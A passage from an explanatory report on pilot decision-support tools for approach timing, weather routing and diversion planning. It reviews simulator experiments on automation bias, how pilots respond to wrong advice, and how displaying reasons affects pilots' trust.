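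The aircraft model can also be wrong. If it predicts that the aircraft will lose one knot every second but the true rate is 0.8, slowing from 220 to 170 knots takes about 62 seconds instead of 50. The aircraft covers another two-thirds of a mile in that time. One possible cause is ice protection, which raises the engines' idle speed and so makes it harder to slow down. The researchers excluded approaches with ice protection on from the 2019 comparison. For the A320neo, DLR adjusted its model using recorded flights, and the airlines then ran LNAS without giving pilots its advice, as NASA had done with TAP. (The worked safety case later in the report includes a stress test for such predictors.)

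Frequent recalculation corrects many errors before they grow, but it also changes the recommended times. A pilot might see that the gear is due in 40 seconds, turn to answer the controller, and look back 15 seconds later to find that it is due now. The new time is correct, but the pilot has lost the 25 seconds they expected to have left. If the times jump often, pilots will stop planning around them. A display could limit small changes, but it would then be slower to show a real one.

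### How serious a timing error would be

The check at 1,000 feet is a strong barrier against most errors. The pilots can see the speed, flaps, gear and thrust on certified instruments, whatever the tablet recommends. If they slowed down too late on LNAS's advice, they can go around. This protection is similar to the controller's check on a TAP route, except that it depends on the same pilots who followed the advice. It is also imperfect in practice, as about 12% of the 667 Zurich approaches did not meet the criteria at 1,000 feet. A go-around also uses fuel, and a crew as short of it as the Ryanair crew in 2025 might not have enough.

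The consequences of an error also depend on the type of recommendation. If LNAS misplaces the best point for lowering the gear by half a mile, the result is usually some extra noise or fuel burn. An error in a latest safe point is more serious, because a crew may treat that point as permission to wait. CHAP-E displays such a limit as the end of the amber bar, and Gerber and colleagues suggest adding one to a future assistant. If the limit is half a mile too late, a crew that uses all the time available will not be stabilised. The limit therefore needs a safety margin larger than the likely prediction error, and a developer could not simply reuse the evidence gathered for the best point.

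### Pilot intent, nuisance warnings and attention

Both assistants have to interpret what the pilots do. In an example from Benton and colleagues, the plan calls for 163 knots and the crew sets 165. CHAP-E has to determine whether the later steps still work at that speed. If they do, it can remove the action from the display. If the check is too strict, CHAP-E will keep prompting for a step that the pilots think they have completed. If the check is too lenient, it may remove a step that still matters.

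Software can detect what a crew does more easily than why. A crew may stay fast because a controller asked them to, or lower the gear early to lose height. CHAP-E's developers accept that software cannot identify every human error without knowing what the person intended. They assume only that no pilot means to break a safety limit or miss the goal of the flight. But that goal can change by radio, and if the crew accepts a different runway and nobody tells the software, it will keep giving advice for the old one.

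Misread intentions also lead to nuisance warnings. CHAP-E limits these by warning at the end of the preferred window, not as soon as the ideal moment passes. But suppose an approach has ten timed actions and crews deliberately perform 5% of them after the window. They would hear an average of one unnecessary warning every two approaches. If they truly forget an action once in 200 approaches, they would hear about 100 unnecessary warnings for each useful one. Many would probably stop listening, and this under-reliance would make the spoken "gear down" less effective when a crew had really forgotten the gear.

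Even correct advice can distract pilots. Before the 2022 flights, the Swiss team assessed the risks of using LNAS. The hazards it identified included time spent looking down at the tablet and mistakes in entering data, since pilots had to type in the waypoints and the wind on the ground. In response, the team simplified the display, added a warning for unreliable data and required pilots to be trained before using LNAS. Moving the advice to the main displays, as DYNCAT did, reduces the time spent looking down. It also puts the advice next to certified information, where pilots may trust it more.

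### AIR-DA and what pilots want to know

An assistant that followed the radio could avoid some of these mistakes, because it would have the controller's latest instruction. During taxi and take-off, AIR-DA, the Airborne Digital Assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, tracks the pilots' conversation with air traffic control and helps them follow instructions and clearances. It also supports decisions in cruise and preparations for landing. But following the radio adds a new source of error, misheard speech. An assistant that recorded "one six zero knots" as "one eight zero" would plan the approach for the wrong speed.

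From 29 September to 30 October 2025, DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew three situations, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions, assessed their workload and situation awareness, and afterwards asked how far they trusted the system. When DLR described the study that November, it was still evaluating the data and gave no results, so the study does not yet show whether AIR-DA lowers workload or whether pilots trust it appropriately.

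The design fills a gap in the LNAS trials. Eye tracking can show whether pilots look at the assistant instead of their instruments, which interviews cannot. Comparing each pilot with and without the assistant also removes differences in skill between groups. But pilots will find the same situation easier the second time, so half need to start with the assistant and half without it. DLR also wants to know whether AIR-DA could support a pilot flying alone. Results for a lone pilot would not transfer directly to a crew of two, where the second pilot can question the advice.

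*DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports on LOKI, DLR's four-year project on AI for pilots and air traffic controllers. Pilots wanted to know why a system recommended something and what its limitations were before they would rely on it, and trust developed gradually. For timing advice, a short reason such as "gear now: 15 knots fast at 1,000 feet" would let a pilot check the claim against the speed and height on the instruments, while a full account of the calculation would take too long to read. These findings describe what makes pilots willing to accept advice, but an explanation based on the wrong wind or distance can sound as convincing as a correct one.

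## How pilots respond to wrong advice: simulator experiments from 1994 to 2001

The airline crews who tried LNAS liked its advice, but the trials did not test how they would respond to wrong advice. Between 1994 and 2001, researchers in the United States published three sets of simulator experiments on this question. Pilots received a poor route, a false engine-fire message or a wrong report of ice. In the route experiment, they thought aloud so the researchers could follow how they reached a bad decision.

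### Three versions of a route planner

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They worked at a desktop computer with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the route, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed the turbulence on each leg and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel.

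Ten pilots used each of three versions of the software. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the software calculated the time, fuel and best altitudes. In the constraints version, they could also set the worst turbulence and rain they would accept, and the software found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version included both tools and also displayed a finished route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. By default, this route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

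After about 90 minutes of training, every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who chose the option the software favoured. For the Oakland and Albuquerque flights, it counts any route on the same side of the storm as the favoured one.

| Flight | What the software favoured | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
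| Portland to Northbrook | A reasonable route close to the north of a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | The more efficient northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | A poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | The northern side, which was open to debate | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The software helped on the Oakland flight. The storm looked smaller to the south, but a southern route ran into headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Four of the sketching pilots chose it, and three pilots in that group never opened the wind map.

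On the Portland flight, every pilot went north of the storm, but most of the sketching pilots stayed further away from it. The think-aloud records show why. A pilot drawing the route leg by leg came to a waypoint where he had to turn towards the destination or continue around the storm. He zoomed in to decide, saw that the shorter leg passed close to the storm's forecast position, and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 looked at the software's route on the national map and concluded that it was fine.

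Either choice was acceptable in that weather, but the researchers had not expected the difference, and they admitted they too had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast. They concluded that designers cannot rely on general predictions about how a tool will affect its users and need to test it with pilots in many situations.

### A poor route between two storms

The Cheyenne flight showed a weakness in how the software handled weather. Storms rose to 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a route just beside a predicted storm as clear. With the default limits, it proposed flying east between two severe storms that might merge, on a route extremely close to the predicted position of one of them.

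If a pilot relaxed the limits to accept light turbulence and rain, the software proposed a much better western route, so the stricter setting gave the more dangerous result. As at Belfast, the flaw was in the specification, which counted mild turbulence in the west against a route but not the chance of a storm growing in the east.

Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, though nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the constraints version. Several pilots in the automatic group made the same mistake. They produced a western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and went back to the eastern route without considering how the storms beside it might change. One of them said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

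A sketching pilot chose the same poor route without any suggestion. He decided only where to go next at each waypoint, so he never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the better western route. Removing the recommendation does not prevent bad choices, and on the Oakland flight it led to more inefficient ones.

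A NASA report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but this compares four pilots out of ten with one out of ten. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time. Four out of ten is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The Portland result is much stronger evidence that a suggestion changes what pilots choose, since chance would produce such a difference less than once in 200 experiments. The pilots had also just seen two good suggestions before the Cheyenne flight, which may have made them more trusting.

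Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers. They trace brittleness to situations designers cannot anticipate, models designers deliberately simplify, wrong expectations of how the software will behave, and mistakes in building it. Developers usually rely on a human to catch the resulting errors. Smith and colleagues found that this safeguard weakens if the recommendation appears while people are still assessing the problem, because the recommendation influences how they see the situation and judge the alternatives.

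On the Albuquerque flight, it was unclear what counted as wrong advice. The northern route saved 167 kg of fuel and three minutes, but the storm was moving north-east, and pilots normally pass a storm on its upwind side. A third of the pilots chose to go south. Scoring every rejected recommendation as under-reliance would have marked them down for a cautious, reasonable decision.

### False messages and false memories

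Route suggestions appear occasionally or on request, but pilots rely on automated warnings throughout the flight. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied two kinds of error that this reliance can cause: omission errors, in which a pilot misses a problem because no automated cue pointed to it, and commission errors, in which a pilot acts on a wrong cue although other information contradicts it. They had airline pilots who were used to electronic displays fly scenarios in which both errors were possible.

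One event was a false engine-fire message. A real fire usually produces other signs, such as a warning bell or abnormal engine readings, so a pilot can check for these before acting. Shutting down a healthy engine because of the message alone would be a commission error. In April 2025, a Ryanair crew made the opposite choice and kept an engine running after confirming a fuel leak. A planning assistant that recommends a shutdown therefore has to guard against both errors. A display that makes pilots obey true messages more quickly will probably have the same effect with false ones.

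The researchers tried to make some pilots more careful by making them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, so this finding does not show that an airline can create the attitude through training.

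Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions afterwards were likely to remember expected cues that had not been there. A pilot might sincerely recall an abnormal temperature that would have confirmed the fire. This matters for evaluating planning assistants because developers often ask pilots how they used them. The LNAS airline trial relied on pilots' comments about workload, and those comments could not have shown whether the crews checked the wind or the remaining distance. To find that out, researchers need recordings of which pages pilots opened, or eye tracking like DLR's.

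In a companion experiment, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick divided 80 students into two groups on a basic flight simulator and gave one group an automated aid. The aid was usually right, but it missed some events and gave a wrong prompt on others. On those events, the group without the aid, which relied only on the instruments, did much better. Because the participants were students rather than pilots, the size of the difference is weak evidence about airline crews. But the result suggests that an aid that is usually right can make people worse at using the sources they already have.

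### Ice reports and ice commands

Pilots have far less time to respond to ice than to a storm ahead, and a mistaken diagnosis can be fatal because the right action for a wing stall can make a tailplane stall worse, and vice versa. If ice makes the wings stall, pilots lower the nose and add power. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and pilots generally need to pull back and retract the flaps.

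*Presenting in-flight icing information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2002) describes an Ice Management System, then in development, that informs crews when ice forms, how it develops and how it affects the aircraft's handling and performance. Such a system can use a status display, which reports the condition (for example, "ice on tailplane"), or a command display, which shows an action ("retract flaps"). In the terms used for planning assistants, the status display gives information and the command display gives a recommendation.

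Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared status and command displays in an experiment with 27 pilots. Nine had a status display, nine a command display and nine no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Across those approaches, the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

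Both the status display and the command display helped pilots when accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots handled the ice less well than those with no aid. The harm was particularly large with the command display and with unfamiliar icing. One likely reason is that a pilot with a status display still has to work out what to do, and may notice then that the report does not match the aircraft's behaviour. A command removes that step, and although a pilot who knows the type of icing well can still work out the action from memory, pilots need the most help with unfamiliar icing.

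Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard is stricter than it needs to be, as an invented example shows. Suppose pilots lose control on 10 of every 100 icing approaches without help. With a status display they lose control on 5 if it is right and 20 if it is wrong. With a command display the figures are 4 and 40. If *r* is the share of reports that are correct, the expected losses per 100 approaches are:

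status = 5*r* + 20(1 − *r*)

command = 4*r* + 40(1 − *r*)

The status display is better than flying without help if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. The command display must be right more than 83% of the time to be better than no help, and it becomes better than the status display only above about 95%. At 99%, the command display would lead to 4.4 losses and the status display to 5.2. These figures hold only if pilots react to a wrong command in the same way however rare it is. If they check less as the aid becomes more reliable, the 40 losses expected when the command is wrong will rise, and so will the reliability at which commands become worthwhile.

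The experiment's 540 approaches also provide less information than 540 independent ones would, because approaches flown by the same pilot tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3, each group's 180 approaches provide only about as much information as 27 independent ones. The findings are therefore more reliable on the direction of the effects than on their size.

### Different causes and different remedies

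Layton and colleagues regard "over-reliance", which could describe all of these errors, as too shallow a label to help a designer. The experiments point to at least three ways wrong advice affects a pilot.

In a narrowed search, the pilot considers fewer options. On the Portland flight, none of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the software worked out routes on both sides of the storm, while four of the ten sketching pilots did. The researchers propose displaying the best route on each side so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that pilots may then fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

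Biased reading happens when pilots look at the evidence but judge it unevenly. It fits the Cheyenne flight better, because the pilots with the automatic version searched more widely than the others. They judged the western route harshly for its turbulence and the eastern one leniently despite the storms. Adding a second route would not have helped, since most of them had already made one. They needed to see that the eastern route would become dangerous if the forecast was slightly wrong. The software could have warned that this route passed too close to a developing storm, or not proposed it. False memories may also come from biased reading, if pilots saw a normal instrument reading and took it as confirming the fire. But they may never have looked at the instrument and filled in the cue later, and researchers cannot tell from the pilots' recollections which happened.

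Time pressure reduces checking even when a pilot knows what to check. It cannot explain the Cheyenne result, because the pilots had about an hour and a half for four problems. It is a much more plausible explanation in the icing experiment, where the aircraft was already on approach. But that experiment did not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the urgency was the same with both displays. To isolate it, researchers would have to give pilots the same wrong advice with different amounts of time to respond. If pilots with more time caught many more errors, the remedy would be earlier advice, such as a fuel warning to the Ryanair crew before the Edinburgh approach. Otherwise, earlier advice would do little to help pilots catch mistakes.

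### How far the results apply today

No one can take the 40% from the Cheyenne flight as the rate at which today's pilots would accept bad advice. It comes from ten pilots and one deliberately difficult situation. It is still far above the one in 10,000 that the opening example allowed for hazardous advice, and even the bottom of its statistical range, 12%, is more than a thousand times too high. (The worked safety case returns to how such catch rates can support an argument.)

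The simulation was also much simpler than a flight. Layton, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*, call it a part-task simulation, meaning that it reproduced only the planning task. Each pilot worked without a colleague, a dispatcher or a controller, any of whom might have objected to flying between two severe storms. But the pilots also didn't have to fly the aircraft, answer the radio or deal with a fault. A real crew has more people to catch an error and less time to do it, so the experiment could overstate or understate how often crews would miss one.

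Wrong advice was also unusually common. The automatic version gave a clearly poor suggestion on one of four flights, whereas a pilot might use a good planning assistant for years without seeing one. Pilots are probably less watchful when bad advice is that rare, so they would catch a smaller share of it than they did in the laboratory.

The pilots in the route experiment had only an hour and a half of training on the software. Today's crews use tablets on every flight, so they may know a tool's weak points better, or may have stopped checking it because it is nearly always right. Regulators now warn crews about the problem, as the UK CAA did in July 2026, but the attempt to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable failed, so warnings may not help much either.

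Researchers still disagree about how well laboratory findings predict behaviour in complex workplaces. The analysis of 18 experiments that Xu cites gave rise to the "lumberjack effect", in which the more automation helps while it works, the more performance suffers when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the effect applies to complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that Jamieson and Skraaning had found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. A proper test needs professional crews, realistic work and advice that is sometimes wrong.

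Automation bias has persisted since the old displays were replaced. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University, links it to harm in other fields, ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. In aviation, researchers have begun to test alternatives to finished recommendations. In the diversion experiment reported in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots commented in favour of support for gathering information quickly.

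Planning software has improved more than the evidence about how pilots use it. A planner can now test a route against many possible forecasts, which would probably have ruled out the path between the two Texas storms. But its designers still have to choose which factors to leave out, such as whether an airport will accept a diversion, and pilots may overlook the same factors.

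## Choosing a diversion airport with an automated planner

NASA built the Emergency Landing Planner to help crews choose where to land, and tried it with airline pilots in 2010. Later researchers tested whether pilots trust such a planner more when they can see its reasons. They also compared recommending an airport with helping pilots choose one themselves.

### How the Emergency Landing Planner ranks runways

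The planner is meant for aircraft with serious damage or failures, which may have to land unusually fast or may turn well in only one direction. Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues describe in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* how it searches for a route to every runway within range. It scatters 1,000 points through the airspace, including the aircraft's position and an approach point for each runway, and joins each point to its 100 nearest neighbours, which gives 100,000 possible legs.

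A risk model estimates the chance of flying each leg successfully. It accounts for how well the crew can still control the aircraft, storms and icing on the way, and the cloud, visibility and wind at the airport. It also includes the runway, the emergency services and the number of people living under the approach. The A* search algorithm builds routes leg by leg, first extending those with the lowest sum of risk so far and estimated risk ahead. The planner produces a ranked list of options in under six seconds, so it can update the list as the aircraft moves.

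A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why an airport with a long runway may rank low. Suppose the crew has a 99% chance of reaching the airport safely, an 80% chance of completing an approach through snow, and a 70% chance of landing in a strong crosswind. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 55%. For a runway half as long, with clear air and a headwind, the chances might be 97%, 97% and 92%, which gives 87% overall. The real model also allows for interactions between risks. For example, a damaged aircraft that has to land fast needs more runway but also benefits more from a headwind.

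### Five crews with a damaged aircraft

Five airline crews each flew 16 runs over two days in a full-motion simulator. The researchers varied the damage, the weather and the location. On each run the crew had one of three aids: a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, a list ranked by risk but without routes, or the full planner.

In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because the best choice was usually a large airport nearby and crews found it easily. In bad weather it generally led to quicker decisions. In a few difficult cases, crews took more than 20 minutes with the simple list and four or five with the planner. In 16 minutes of holding, the Ryanair 737 that landed at Manchester in 2025 would have burned about 590 kg of fuel, more than half its final reserve.

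Several crews favored a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, although the planner ranked it low. Visibility there was one mile in blowing snow, with a strong wind mostly across the runway. Almost every attempt to land there ended in a crash. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a direct headwind, and crews who chose it generally landed safely.

This was under-reliance, and in the simulator it was fatal. But the display may have contributed, because it marked each option's main risks with two-letter codes and had no room to show their severity. A crew could see that crosswind was a problem at Colorado Springs but not that it made that option far worse than the others.

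Meuleau and colleagues describe many of their results as anecdotal. They had few runs, the crews became familiar with the scenarios, and some crews lost control in easier scenarios on the second afternoon, apparently because they were tired. The planner also had exact information about how the damaged aircraft would handle, which it would lack after real damage. Even so, the crews considered the roughness of the terrain around the approach, which the risk model left out. The researchers also concluded that the model should give more weight to touchdown speed, because tyres can burst in a fast landing.

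Certification was another obstacle because the researchers did not know how to verify that the planner would give the best recommendation in every case. They suggested putting much of it on a handheld device, which would not need certification. But sending a damaged aircraft to the wrong runway could be catastrophic, and an electronic flight bag (EFB) application is allowed today only if its failure would have no more than a minor effect. A more modest claim would be easier to verify, for example that every runway on the list is open, long enough and within reach.

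### Whether reasons change trust

NASA developed the planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), which also handles less serious diversions. NASA designed it for a ground operator supporting several aircraft with reduced crews. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as that operator. In each of six scenarios, the pilots had to find landing places for six aircraft under time pressure.

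The pilots saw one of three displays. The basic display showed the recommended runway. The second added the chance of landing there, such as 55%. The third also gave reasons for that figure, covering the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing. Pilots could consult the underlying weather reports and charts with all three displays. The best option had at least an 80% chance of success for half of the aircraft and a 40 to 65% chance for the other half.

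The pilots rated their trust in a questionnaire after using each display. Trust was highest with the display that gave reasons and lowest with the basic display, and the difference was statistically significant. With the basic display, the pilots looked up the weather or charts behind a recommendation about 63% of the time. The extra information in the other two displays reduced this to between 28 and 44%. When the best option was low-risk, they looked at alternatives 74% of the time with the basic display and less than 40% with the others. When it was high-risk, they looked at alternatives about three-quarters of the time with every display.

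Adding the reasons made little difference to this behaviour once pilots had the percentage. According to the abstract, pilots agreed with the planner more as the display included more explanation, but the detailed results show no statistically significant effect. Pilots followed between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the condition.

Less checking saves time if the planner is right. In this experiment the recommended runway was always the best according to the planner's own risk model, so Sadler and colleagues could not measure how often pilots would catch a bad recommendation. A planner might use an old weather report and still display a reassuring 95%. If only pilots who opened the current report noticed, then at the checking rates for low-risk aircraft, about 37% of pilots would miss the error with the basic display and about 70% would miss it with the percentage.

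The percentage is also easy to misread. It is the chance of landing on the first attempt, so 55% does not mean a 45% chance of crashing. Most of the remaining 45% may be go-arounds, which are routine for an aircraft with plenty of fuel but dangerous for one without. Two airports with the same percentage can therefore carry very different risks.

An earlier experiment came closer to testing bad advice. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) showed 12 pilots recommendations from the Emergency Landing Planner on slides, with the same three levels of explanation. In three of the six scenarios, the pilots had information the planner lacked, such as a passenger's serious illness. The pilots ranked the airports themselves, and the researchers compared their order with the planner's using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order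 and 0 means no relation.

| Scenario | No evaluation | Percentage | Percentage and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same facts as the pilots | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Closer agreement is desirable in the first row but not in the second. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing and caused over-trust. The rise from 0.20 to 0.42 was not statistically significant, and differences between the scenarios could explain it. But their explanation is plausible, because a true statement that the crosswind is too strong can still draw attention away from the hospital that the planner did not consider. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons, so the designers would not have learned of this problem from the pilots' preferences.

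*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2024) similarly reports that non-specialists in experiments over-relied on AI advice, particularly in difficult decisions and after repeated use. Explaining which inputs had influenced the advice did not effectively prevent this.

### Four versions of a diversion assistant

*Beyond Recommendations* describes an experiment in which 32 airline pilots used one of four versions of a diversion assistant. They came from four German airlines, and all but two were first officers. Each flew alone in a desktop A320 simulator with the assistant on a tablet beside it. Every version had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flight time and remaining fuel for each.

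- The baseline version showed only the map and table, and only once the emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also appeared after the emergency began. The pilot selected the type of emergency, and the software ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended.
- Continuous support was available from the start of the flight. It coloured possible problems yellow or red, such as a wet runway, and adjusted the colours to the type of emergency. It never recommended an airport.
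- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

Eight pilots used each version, and all flew the same three scenarios in the same order. They thought aloud while deciding, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

### How the score ranks airports

The assistant scores airports with a formula that the researchers tuned by hand, not with machine learning, although they describe it as AI. The software multiplies an airport's subscore for each criterion, such as flight time or crosswind, by a weight and adds the results. Each subscore is piecewise linear (its graph is made of straight lines with different slopes), and an airport loses more points for missing a limit than it gains for beating it by the same amount.

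The following example uses invented limits and weights. The margin is the fraction of the limit by which an airport meets or misses a criterion. The subscore is the margin if the airport meets the criterion and four times the margin if it misses it.

| Criterion | Limit | Airport A | Subscore for A | Airport B | Subscore for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | At most 30 minutes | 18 minutes | +0.4 | 27 minutes | +0.1 |
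| Crosswind | At most 20 knots | 22 knots | −0.4 | 10 knots | +0.5 |
| Runway | At least 2,000 m | 2,600 m | +0.3 | 2,400 m | +0.2 |

If flight time has a weight of 2 and the other criteria have a weight of 1, the scores are:

A = 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

B = 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9

The software recommends B. If the weight for flight time is 4 instead, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.1, so the software recommends A. The ranking reverses when the weight passes about 2.7, even though the weather, runways and aircraft are the same.

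A higher weight on time makes sense when a passenger is having a heart attack, but it also puts an airport where the crosswind exceeds the limit at the top of the ranking. In a weighted sum, a big advantage on one criterion can outweigh a failure on another. To prevent this, designers would have to make the planner exclude such airports before it calculates the scores. They could also have it warn pilots when a small change in the weights would reverse the ranking.

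Testing the arithmetic is easy, but developers also need evidence that the weights suit each type of emergency and that no important criterion is missing, because leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

### Three emergencies, one of them a test of bad advice

In the first scenario, an engine failed on the way from Geneva to London. The assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers designed this scenario so that pilots would see the assistant give good advice before it gave worse advice.

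The second scenario involved a suspected heart attack on a flight between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The assistant recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this recommendation, because four other pilots they had consulted while designing the scenarios had said they would go to Faro or back to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 participating pilots chose Casablanca, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro. The one exception had the baseline version. The researchers therefore learned nothing from this scenario about how pilots handle advice they disagree with.

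The third scenario was therefore the only test of bad advice. About an hour before landing in Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But it did not account for the other Hamburg-bound aircraft that also had to divert. In the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Airports on the way, such as Berlin, were better choices, although the researchers had given them slightly worse weather to make Hanover look attractive.

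The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant considered only what was in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic. If a pilot asked about the traffic or expected to be able to land anyway, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Rejected Hanover for other reasons |
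|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

### What eight pilots per version can show

The difference between six and one is the strongest result. If recommendations had no effect, an increase this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. However, the researchers tested only for an increase, and they compared three versions with the baseline. Testing for a difference in either direction doubles the probability to 4%, and a strict correction for the three comparisons raises it to 12%. The finding is still credible because the pilots' spoken reasoning supports it. The two in the recommendation group who avoided Hanover had both set the recommendations aside and thought about the problem themselves.

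The count also includes two baseline pilots who avoided the trap without noticing it. They chose Berlin because it was closer and never examined Hanover in detail. Only five pilots in the baseline and two with the recommendation version thought of the traffic, a difference that could easily be chance. So the recommendation may have done harm partly by suggesting Hanover to pilots who would not otherwise have considered it.

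The sample is too small to show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The researchers tested each version only against the baseline. Under the same test, chance would produce the difference between six and four about 60% of the time, and the difference between six and three about 30% of the time. The combined version may well be better than recommendations alone, but establishing that would take a much larger experiment.

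Continuous support also influenced pilots. It coloured Berlin's runway red because braking there was "medium to good", a slight limitation that the baseline pilots dismissed in a few words or ignored. Many pilots with coloured tables found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the braking acceptable. One with continuous support said the red was why she had looked at Hanover. An assistant can therefore influence pilots without recommending anything, and its designers need to validate the colour thresholds as carefully as the ranking.

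### Decision times and pilots' views

After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds faster on average than pilots with the baseline version. Those with continuous support were 99 seconds faster than baseline, and those with the combined version were 119 seconds faster. The 85-second difference fell just short of statistical significance. The three assisted groups did not differ significantly.

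In the medical emergency, pilots were 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone. The researchers call this significant, but they used a looser threshold than usual, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The likely explanation is that many pilots had already picked Casablanca for any urgent problem, so they only had to glance at the screen to confirm that the assistant recommended it too. Pilots with recommendations alone started checking Casablanca only when it appeared on the screen. When Hamburg closed, pilots were under no time pressure, and the difference between the two versions was not significant.

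The timing favours continuous support because the clock started only when the pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode, and pilots with continuous support had already been studying the airports by then. That preparation is useful in an emergency, but in the simulator it took only a few minutes, and the pilots knew that something was about to go wrong. An airline crew would have to keep it up for hours on flights where almost nothing happens.

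Pilots' preparation also goes out of date. Securing the failed engine took several minutes, and as the aircraft moved, what the pilots had learned about nearby airports became less useful. Most had prepared for an urgent landing before the closure at Hamburg, but afterwards they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of information as the assistant's greatest benefit, and even the baseline version provided it. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the coloured warnings in principle, though seven stressed that the colours had to make sense.

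Seventeen pilots asked what the assistant's figures included, far more than asked how it weighted the criteria. For example, they asked whether "remaining fuel" included the final reserve. For the Ryanair 737 at Manchester, misunderstanding that label would have meant an error of 1,101 kg. A clear definition beside the number would help more here than an explanation of the formula.

Pilots could also edit the criteria. Some were surprised that the planner did not recommend their favourite airport, so they relaxed limits they considered unimportant until it appeared, and took this as confirmation of their choice. Editing the criteria gives pilots control, but this confirmation is weak because they changed the criteria until their choice met them. Another pilot could not get the planner to recommend his choice however he changed the criteria, which led him to reconsider.

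### Two smaller studies

HARVIS is a European project to develop a diversion assistant for a pilot flying alone. In *HARVIS*, Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022) tested the assistant with eight pilots in an A320 simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university. The assistant ranks airports and colour-codes their advantages and drawbacks. In less urgent cases, it also uses neural networks trained on past flights to predict which runway the aircraft will land on and what path it will take. Predictions based on normal flights may be inaccurate for an aircraft with a failed engine.

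The pilots took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport after an engine failure, and 3 minutes 37 seconds in a medical emergency. The developers consider this fast compared with the usual process, but no group worked without the assistant, so the study does not show how much time the assistant saved. Five of the eight pilots could not say which airport they would have chosen without it.

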